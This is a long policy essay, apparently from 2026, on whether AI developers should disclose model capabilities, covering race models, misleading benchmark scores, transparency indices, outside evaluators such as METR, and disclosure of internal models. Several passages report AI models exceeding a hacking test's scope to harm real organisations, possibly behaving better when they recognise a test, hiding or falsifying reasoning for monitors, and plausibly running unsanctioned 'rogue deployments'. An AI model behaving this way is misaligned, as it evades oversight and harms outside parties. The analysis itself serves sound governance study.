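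Product launches have prompted similar reactions. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, as Google's chief executive had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, which had been planned for later that month. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the release was a direct result of the code red, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*.

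Altman was more open about the effect of DeepSeek's R1. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, he wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). It is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, was already due at about that time, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*

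A company might hurry its response to a rival's product because the product takes customers, even if it had known the product's test scores for months. Mythos Preview is a better test of the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities, because it was not on general sale. A week after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models. That programme had existed since February, and Ding concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

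An earlier release date also doesn't prove that safety was weaker. It cuts testing short only if the tests were unfinished, and an outsider can't tell without knowing which tests the company had planned and which it dropped.

### Which assumptions fit 2026?

So far, AI has not been a winner-take-all race. Open-weight models follow the leading models within months, and companies in second place still sell their products. Under these conditions, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports openness about capabilities. That would change if a company could use its AI to improve the next one so quickly that a lead of a few weeks became permanent.

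Races may also become more decisive as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a weapon, and the government spent far more on trying to build one first.

They advised openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and in 2023 they cited experts who thought that transformative AI was decades away. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year suggests that AI is at a much later stage. Under the same model, secrecy could now be the better choice, although nobody has measured how decisive a lead in AI would be.

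Other assumptions in the models fit less well. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in 2026, so a company does not have to win a race to cause harm. Rivals are also rarely ignorant of secret work, because staff change jobs and rumours spread. Without publication, companies often have a distorted picture of what others can do. This is worse than the private case in either model, where a team at least knows the range of capabilities its rival might have.

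Both models also treat the gap between competitors as fixed, but publication can narrow it. If published methods helped a follower reduce a known gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster in the first model would rise from 20% to 60% at moderate enmity. This risk is a stronger argument against releasing a language model's details than against releasing its test scores, though scores can also narrow the gap if they lead a rival to invest, as GPT-3's results apparently did.

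A wide gap can still be dangerous if the rivals are hostile enough. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind a only moderately hostile rival holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related study in which a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. Keeping methods secret to preserve a lead may therefore be safer when the rivals are two American companies than when they are hostile states.

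## Can outsiders trust what developers publish?

The arguments for openness hold only if the published information is true. A rival may race to match an ability that doesn't exist if a published score is too high, and a government may ignore a real danger if the score is too low. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish, so outsiders need some way to check the work.

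### How an accurate score can mislead

A developer can mislead people with an accurately reported score by making many attempts and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. If 27 versions are equally good, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the company tried.

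Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Days after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the engineer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The test was small and informal, but the result is hard to explain unless the training data included the older solutions. Readers usually can't tell how serious the problem is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

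Readers also need to know how humans score on the same test, and the comparison depends on which humans are chosen. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that a figure near the 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed. Many tests have no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than an expert's.

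The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. METR's best-known graph shows the length of the tasks that models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model then available succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, the half most like real work. Those models are now old, but any average can hide such a difference between kinds of task.

Other faults in testing, such as giving a model poor tools or too little time, make it look weaker than it is. GPT-3, for example, proved more capable than early tests suggested once people discovered step-by-step prompting. Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably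 unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training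 or awareness of the test. If the newer models recognised the test, their improvement is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The number of runs also matters. If something goes wrong in nine of 43 runs (21%), a tester who stops after ten runs has about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

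A company gains from a score that is too high when it is selling a programming assistant, and from one that is too low when it is reporting on whether its model can help make weapons. Readers should therefore ask about contamination and private versions when a company advertises a skill. Asking how hard the testers tried and whether the model detected that it was being tested is more useful when a company reports that a danger is absent.

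### Grading what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities choose 100 pieces of information, such as the energy used in training or the rules for customers, and award one point for each that a company makes public in enough detail.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
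|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used the reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and how customers use the models. They also graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was well above average. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Of the six companies graded in every edition,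 these two scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

The index is a poor measure of whether the public knows what models can do. In 2025, 34 of the 100 indicators concerned the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. A company that published every capability result but kept its methods private, which would be acceptable under Christiano's argument, could not score much above 66. IBM scored 95, but it is not competing to build the most capable models and probably has less to lose by describing its own. The index also covers only released models, so it provides no information about stronger ones that companies use internally.

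A company earns a point for disclosing information, whether or not the information is right. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

After the 2024 Seoul summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

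These scores are low partly because the standard comes from much older industries. However, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept, all scoring below 25%. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. California can now fine a large developer for not following its own framework, but a framework that only commits the developer to consider a step is difficult to violate.

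Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, but a company may be more or less careful in practice. They also gave credit for making a commitment without judging its quality. Their criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, so a company with a different approach to managing risk would lose marks.

### Late, missing and incomplete reports

A system card is most useful on the day people start using a model. In 2025 several arrived late, and one never appeared.

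| Model | Opened to users | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google's "experimental" label for its release was a weak excuse, because the label does not change what people can do with a model. Time reported in August that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was "not a frontier model". This is a better argument, since a card adds little if a stronger model already has one, but it let OpenAI decide which models count as frontier. California's law has since made timely reports compulsory.

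A timely report can be incomplete even when nobody has hidden anything, and preparing evidence for an outsider can expose the gap. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, its staff found some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

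The same company made a more embarrassing admission in its August risk report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a safeguard gap that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out other lapses disclosed in the document, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. The company would have left these lapses out if it had wanted only to look good.

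When a company discloses faults in its own models, readers cannot know what it left out. Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more faults than one that searches a thousand, and may look less safe as a result. A count of incidents is therefore of little use unless the company also reports how extensively it searched.

### What each remedy can verify

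The easiest remedy is a reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for tests of chemical and biological danger. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test represents, how they tried to draw out the model's ability and how people performed on the same task. Readers can then judge the test's design and compare it with another developer's, but they still have to trust that the test was run as described.

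Outsiders can more reasonably trust what a developer publishes if it has answered specific questions. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about the model and its training. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. A checklist relies on the company's honesty, but if the company answers a precise question falsely, an investigator might later expose the lie.

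Testing by outsiders goes further, and how far depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, and they get little information about it.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and substantial background information.
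- White-box access lets evaluators examine all the workings and train the model further. The company also shares comprehensive information about it.

Black-box tests can show that a model has an ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a different prompt might have succeeded. White-box access helps because evaluators can train the model specifically for a task, and if it still fails, the failure is more convincing.

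Evaluators also need time. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could edit the summary of that evaluation, although METR approved the final text. Longer tests would delay a release, which is one reason companies resist them.

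Even with unlimited access to a model, outside evaluators could not see how the company uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends placing evaluators inside the company, with access to staff, documents and internal systems similar to an employee's. METR ran narrow early trials of this approach, spending three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

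| Remedy | What it can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Whether the described test was well designed | Whether the company ran it that way |
| Black-box testing | That the model has an ability | Whether it lacks one |
| White-box testing | With more confidence, that the model lacks an ability | How the company uses the model |
| Evaluators inside the company | How staff use and monitor models, and which results they left out | Anything the company does not let them see |

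Evaluators who work inside a company learn things that the company does not want published. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what the public gets: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement may be worse than nothing, because a company could present it as approval even if the review was critical. A summary gives the evaluators' conclusions without the detail readers would need to dispute them.

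They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the findings, the supporting evidence and any advice the company has not followed. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether the removed material affected the conclusions. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators as well as the company, as Cotra wants.

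An outside evaluator such as METR is not necessarily independent of the developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

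Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is a more serious problem than social ties between them. Social ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. In a review of the company's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But an evaluator that can lose access has a reason to withhold some criticism, and only a law or binding contract guaranteeing access would remove that reason.

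### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026.

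METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

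The unpublished evidence therefore changed the reason for the verdict more than the verdict itself. That reason determines how long the verdict will hold. Good monitoring might keep working for some time as models improve, but a model's limitations can disappear with the next release. Someone who had read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. The public still did not get the examples, so readers know which conclusions the evidence supported but can't judge how strong it was.

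A second assessment, in November, gave the public less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where it notes otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

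The subject probably explains much of the difference. Evidence about faster research is likely to reveal how the company does that research, which is what supporters of secrecy want to protect. Their reason may be sound here, but secrecy still leaves the public dependent on METR's word about one of the most important questions in the field. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

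A developer's public wording can be much less precise than its private estimate. Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence is consistent with both 1.97 and 1.2, and readers could not tell which was closer.

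In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some capability results without an evaluator. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version.

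The proof's 17 million lines are too many for anyone to read carefully, but a small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. People still need to check only that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, and that the proof adds no assumptions. They do not have to trust Anthropic or use the model.

Most of the ways a test score can mislead do not apply to such a proof. The model had no published solution to memorise, and the human baseline is clear because people had tried and failed to prove the theorem for 167 years. Even if Anthropic made a thousand attempts and published only the best one, the theorem is still true.

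On 6 October, OpenAI showed what an unreleased model could do by posting 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, the public depended on mathematicians to read the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

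OpenAI's results are more informative about failure than a single famous proof, because outsiders know roughly how many problems the model attempted and can estimate a success rate. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the number of problems at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. That rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and it counts partial progress as well as full solutions.

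Readers also can't tell from a proof how much the computing cost. Far fewer people can use an ability that takes millions of dollars' worth of computing than one that takes a hundred dollars' worth, so a government trying to judge the danger would want to know the cost. It is also hard to tell how much a human contributed. Alpöge said he had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof does not establish what Claude could have done alone.

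The largest omission is dangerous abilities. A company can safely publish a theorem to show that its model is good at mathematics, but it can't safely publish a pathogen's design to show that its model can produce one. Mathematical skill is at best an indirect sign of dangerous abilities, though the weaknesses that unreleased models found in internet cryptography suggest that the two can be closely related. The hashes that Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws come nearest to a solution, because they let the public check a dangerous finding later, but they work only for dangers that somebody can repair. A pathogen's design would have to stay secret permanently, so the public could never check it against a hash.

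## Should disclosure begin before release?

A system card usually appears on the day a model goes on sale. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments and train its successor. A model that the company never sells may get no system card. A disclosure norm tied to release can therefore fail to cover the most capable models when they matter most to AI research.

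### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that an unreleased model can already cause harm. Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it. Someone could steal the weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model. An employee could use the model for private ends. Even during training, the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company's computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

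METR preferred to compare AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which have to be secured long before anyone uses them. It also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end customer misuse by closing public access, and it can stop its own staff from using the model, but the weights could still be stolen as long as they exist and are poorly secured.

METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to publish their policies for deciding when to train a stronger model and when to disclose a dangerous ability. It did not ask them to announce every ability as soon as they found it. It conceded that transparency sometimes weakens security, and that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft.

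Events since then best support the warning about loss of control. Mills (2026) notes in *AI employees sound alarm* that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. METR studied four leading companies in early 2026 and found, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that their internal agents plausibly had the means and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. Starting one is easier than keeping it running once the company tries to shut it down, but neither requires customers to have access.

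### How far ahead are the internal models?

The best public evidence on the gap between internal and public models comes from METR's November 2026 study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and Anthropic's researchers. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

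The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and dated each internal model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

METR was mainly measuring speed. In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton calculated the size of the gap from METR's chart. He compared the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points.

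| Quantity | Estimate | Range | What the range reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal lead over its public models | About 5 AECI points | 4.5 to 5.4 | Different ways of counting the same data |
| Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| The same, under other assumptions | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 | Choices in the analysis, such as how task difficulty is distributed |

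The top of Brinton's range allows for the weeks when one of Anthropic's newest models, Fable, was off the market. His range leaves out any error in the scores, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

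Five points are hard to picture. They can be turned into a delay by dividing by the rate of progress:

delay in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

If the index rose by one point a month, a gap of 5 points would equal five months of progress. At two points a month, it would equal two and a half. These rates are illustrative, but a fixed delay hides more progress as the pace increases. Keeping a model internal for three months would hide three points of progress at the slower rate and six at the faster one.

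The chart probably understates how early Anthropic had each ability, because a small research team may use a model before most employees can. But the index measures well-specified tasks, many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, and METR was uncertain how well the gains carry over to other work. The calculation also covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google may have larger or smaller gaps.

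Leaving out internal models can give a false picture of how quickly AI is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. A reader could argue for that idea from the public models alone. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, and Brinsa says more cautiously that it makes a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Still, governments trying to judge the pace would want the internal models' scores, which they could not have got from any product launch.

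### Models that may never go on sale

Companies may never release some of their newest models. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

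An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The Anthropic spokesperson added that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, and might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

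Mills's sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widely their colleagues share these doubts. The replies do not dispute that the doubts exist, and Anthropic's reply agrees with METR on the main point.

If a company kept its best model for itself, a duty to disclose that starts at release would never apply to it. Mills mentions that a company could sell products for science, mathematics or business while keeping its most capable models internal. A system card for such a product might describe what customers can do with it and leave out most of what the company can do with the model behind it.

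*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company should not delay a public release unless it also delays development and internal use. Its examples include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for more than four months. Anthropic had a good reason for the delay, since defenders needed time to repair software. But while a company holds back a model, it can use that model to build the next one, and the public falls further behind what the company knows.

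### What companies could report about internal models

In a 2026 paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions that a company could answer about the models it uses for AI research and other privileged work.

| Category | Example | Risk of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research skills? | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and may speed up | A delay before publication, or a private report |
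| Usage | Do the models work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | It reveals how the company works and may attract criticism | A broad public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade them | Redacted public documents and secure transfer to evaluators |
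| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | It exposes weak procedures | Confidential outside reviews |

The first row contains the most serious of these risks for a race. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting how much of a company's computing goes to internal models, because a shift towards internal use can show that AI is taking over research. They accept that rivals who saw this might hurry to automate their own research, and suggest giving the figure to regulators instead if it can't be safely summarised.

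They consider descriptions of alignment training fairly safe to publish, since these rarely reveal a specific weakness. Details of monitors are more sensitive because they could help someone evade the monitors. This ranking is right for attackers, but competitors would learn more from the alignment methods than from the monitors. A company therefore has to decide whom it is worried about before deciding what to redact.

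Some of the risks can't be removed. A regulator may read a confidential report and conclude that the company's precautions are inadequate, which may embarrass the company but is one of the purposes of reporting. A harder problem, which Kolt and colleagues also raised, is that companies may examine themselves less closely. They might also use one another's reports to excuse their own weak practices. Reports are also difficult to verify from outside, so a company could understate the abilities of a model that nobody else has seen. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be used against the company later. That seems optimistic for a model that will never be released, since there may be no evidence to contradict the record unless an evaluator gets access inside the company.

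Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic has said that staff using Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, and that it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before wide internal use. Disclosing the length of the testing period is useful because outsiders can judge it, and a day is very little time to find out whether a new model will deceive its testers.

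For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

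If a company regularly answered the second question, its own account would replace calculations like Brinton's. The answer could be as general as saying that an internal model is much better at hacking than any model on sale.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in the system card. A card covers how internal models helped build one product, and may leave out research unrelated to that product. They propose a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If little has changed, the report can mostly confirm the previous one.

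### Release, calendar or threshold

Requiring disclosure at release is practical because companies already test models and write system cards then, and anyone can see when a card is missing. But launches are rushed. If a document can hold up a launch, staff will be under pressure to finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help finish it. A grace period of a month would relieve the pressure but leave the first customers without the information. Neither version covers a model that stays inside the company.

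Periodic reports avoid both problems. A company can write one without delaying a product, and it can cover every model in use. But the reports can come late. Under a 90-day cycle, the next report comes an average of 45 days after a model enters internal use, assuming it enters on a random day, and almost 90 days after if the model has just missed one. Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's staff on 24 February 2026. A report due on 31 March would have come 35 days later, a week before the company announced the model. If staff had received the model on 2 January, the wait would have been 88 days.

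Between reports, outsiders would have to rely on evidence about an earlier model. That is acceptable if progress is gradual and the company's precautions are already strong enough for the models it expects to build over the next several months. It is much less acceptable if AI is speeding up AI research. If the pace of progress doubled, a company that reported every 90 days would need to report every 45 days for each report to cover the same amount of progress as before.

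A duty to disclose from the first day of internal use would solve this in theory, but that day is hard to identify because a company can keep training a model while its staff use successive versions. The rush to finish the paperwork could also be worse than at a launch, because the company's own researchers would be waiting for it.

Under a capability threshold, the company reports once a model can do some specified thing, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided or replace a junior researcher, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. This concentrates effort on the models that matter and lets the company report a dangerous ability within days.

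It is hard to decide when a model has crossed the line. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By the August report, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the early warning line. In November Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

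None of this shows bad faith, since the tests were saturated and the question was hard. But a company that reports only after crossing a threshold must decide for itself whether it has a duty to report yet, and it has reasons to decide that it doesn't.

The threshold could instead be relative. A company might have to report any model that is much more capable than the best one on sale, once staff have used it for a set period. This addresses the gap directly and would spare companies whose internal models are only slightly ahead. Somebody would still have to define "much more capable". A minimum lead in AECI points would be clearer than a verbal description, though it would become less reliable as the benchmarks saturated.

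| Trigger | Covers models that stay internal? | How late can the report be? | Who controls the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No | Months, or never | The company, by choosing when to release |
| Calendar | Yes | Up to the full interval | Whoever sets the dates |
| Capability threshold | Yes | Days, if the company recognises the ability | Mostly the company, through its tests |

A fixed calendar is the best default because a company cannot postpone disclosure by cancelling a launch or interpreting a test generously. A threshold is a useful addition for abilities whose disclosure can't wait, such as finding serious software flaws. System cards should continue, since customers need to know about the version they are buying. California's confidential summaries of internal risks already follow a quarterly schedule, so companies could build on them to produce a public version.

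### Is secret development wrong?

Part of the case for earlier disclosure is ethical. METR argued in 2025 that companies building powerful models in secret expose the public to danger without its knowledge or consent, and that people have a right to know what is coming so that they can influence it or prepare. Its example was an image generator without safeguards that can produce a convincing photograph of anything. Whoever has the generator can fool people unless they know what it can do and can therefore be suspicious of photographs. METR also doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI.

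Secrecy is also a safety problem, because the people who could spot a mistake may not know there is anything to look at. This is particularly true when a model helps train its successor, because a fault may pass into later models before any outsider has examined the first.

The main objection is that disclosure would help other developers move faster. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's study on this ground, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. Even without technical details, news that AI has begun to accelerate research at one company could persuade investors to pay for the same thing at another, much as GPT-3's results apparently persuaded Google and DeepMind.

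It is unclear how much investment the news would attract now. Leading companies already know that automating research is worthwhile. But METR's findings surprised more people than Mowshowitz had thought they would, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial speed-up. If specialists learned something important from a heavily redacted report, some investors and rivals probably did too.

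The two sides are partly talking about different information. A list of experiments or a description of a training method would reveal a research direction. A statement that a company has a stronger model, with a general account of its abilities and uses, reveals much less, though it may still attract money. A company can often address the safety argument privately, by giving the sensitive part to evaluators or officials who do not compete with it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full version of METR's report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what the company knows.

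Private disclosure does not answer the objection about consent, because the public cannot consent to a model without knowing at least that it exists and roughly what it can do. Being told about a risk is also not the same as agreeing to it, so people need some way to object, through their representatives or a regulator, while objecting can still make a difference.

### Using only released models for research

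Brinton proposes a more drastic rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models in their own research and development. The public would then see every model that was helping to build the next one. He thinks the gap between internal and public models intensifies the AI race unnecessarily, and that his rule would be clear and would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China. He does not think the rule would slow AI development enough on its own.

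The rule rests on the sensible principle that if a company considers a model too dangerous for customers, it should hesitate before giving that model access to the code and computers that will produce its successor. The rule would also address the objection in *Beware delaying public deployment*, because delaying a release would automatically delay the model's use in research.

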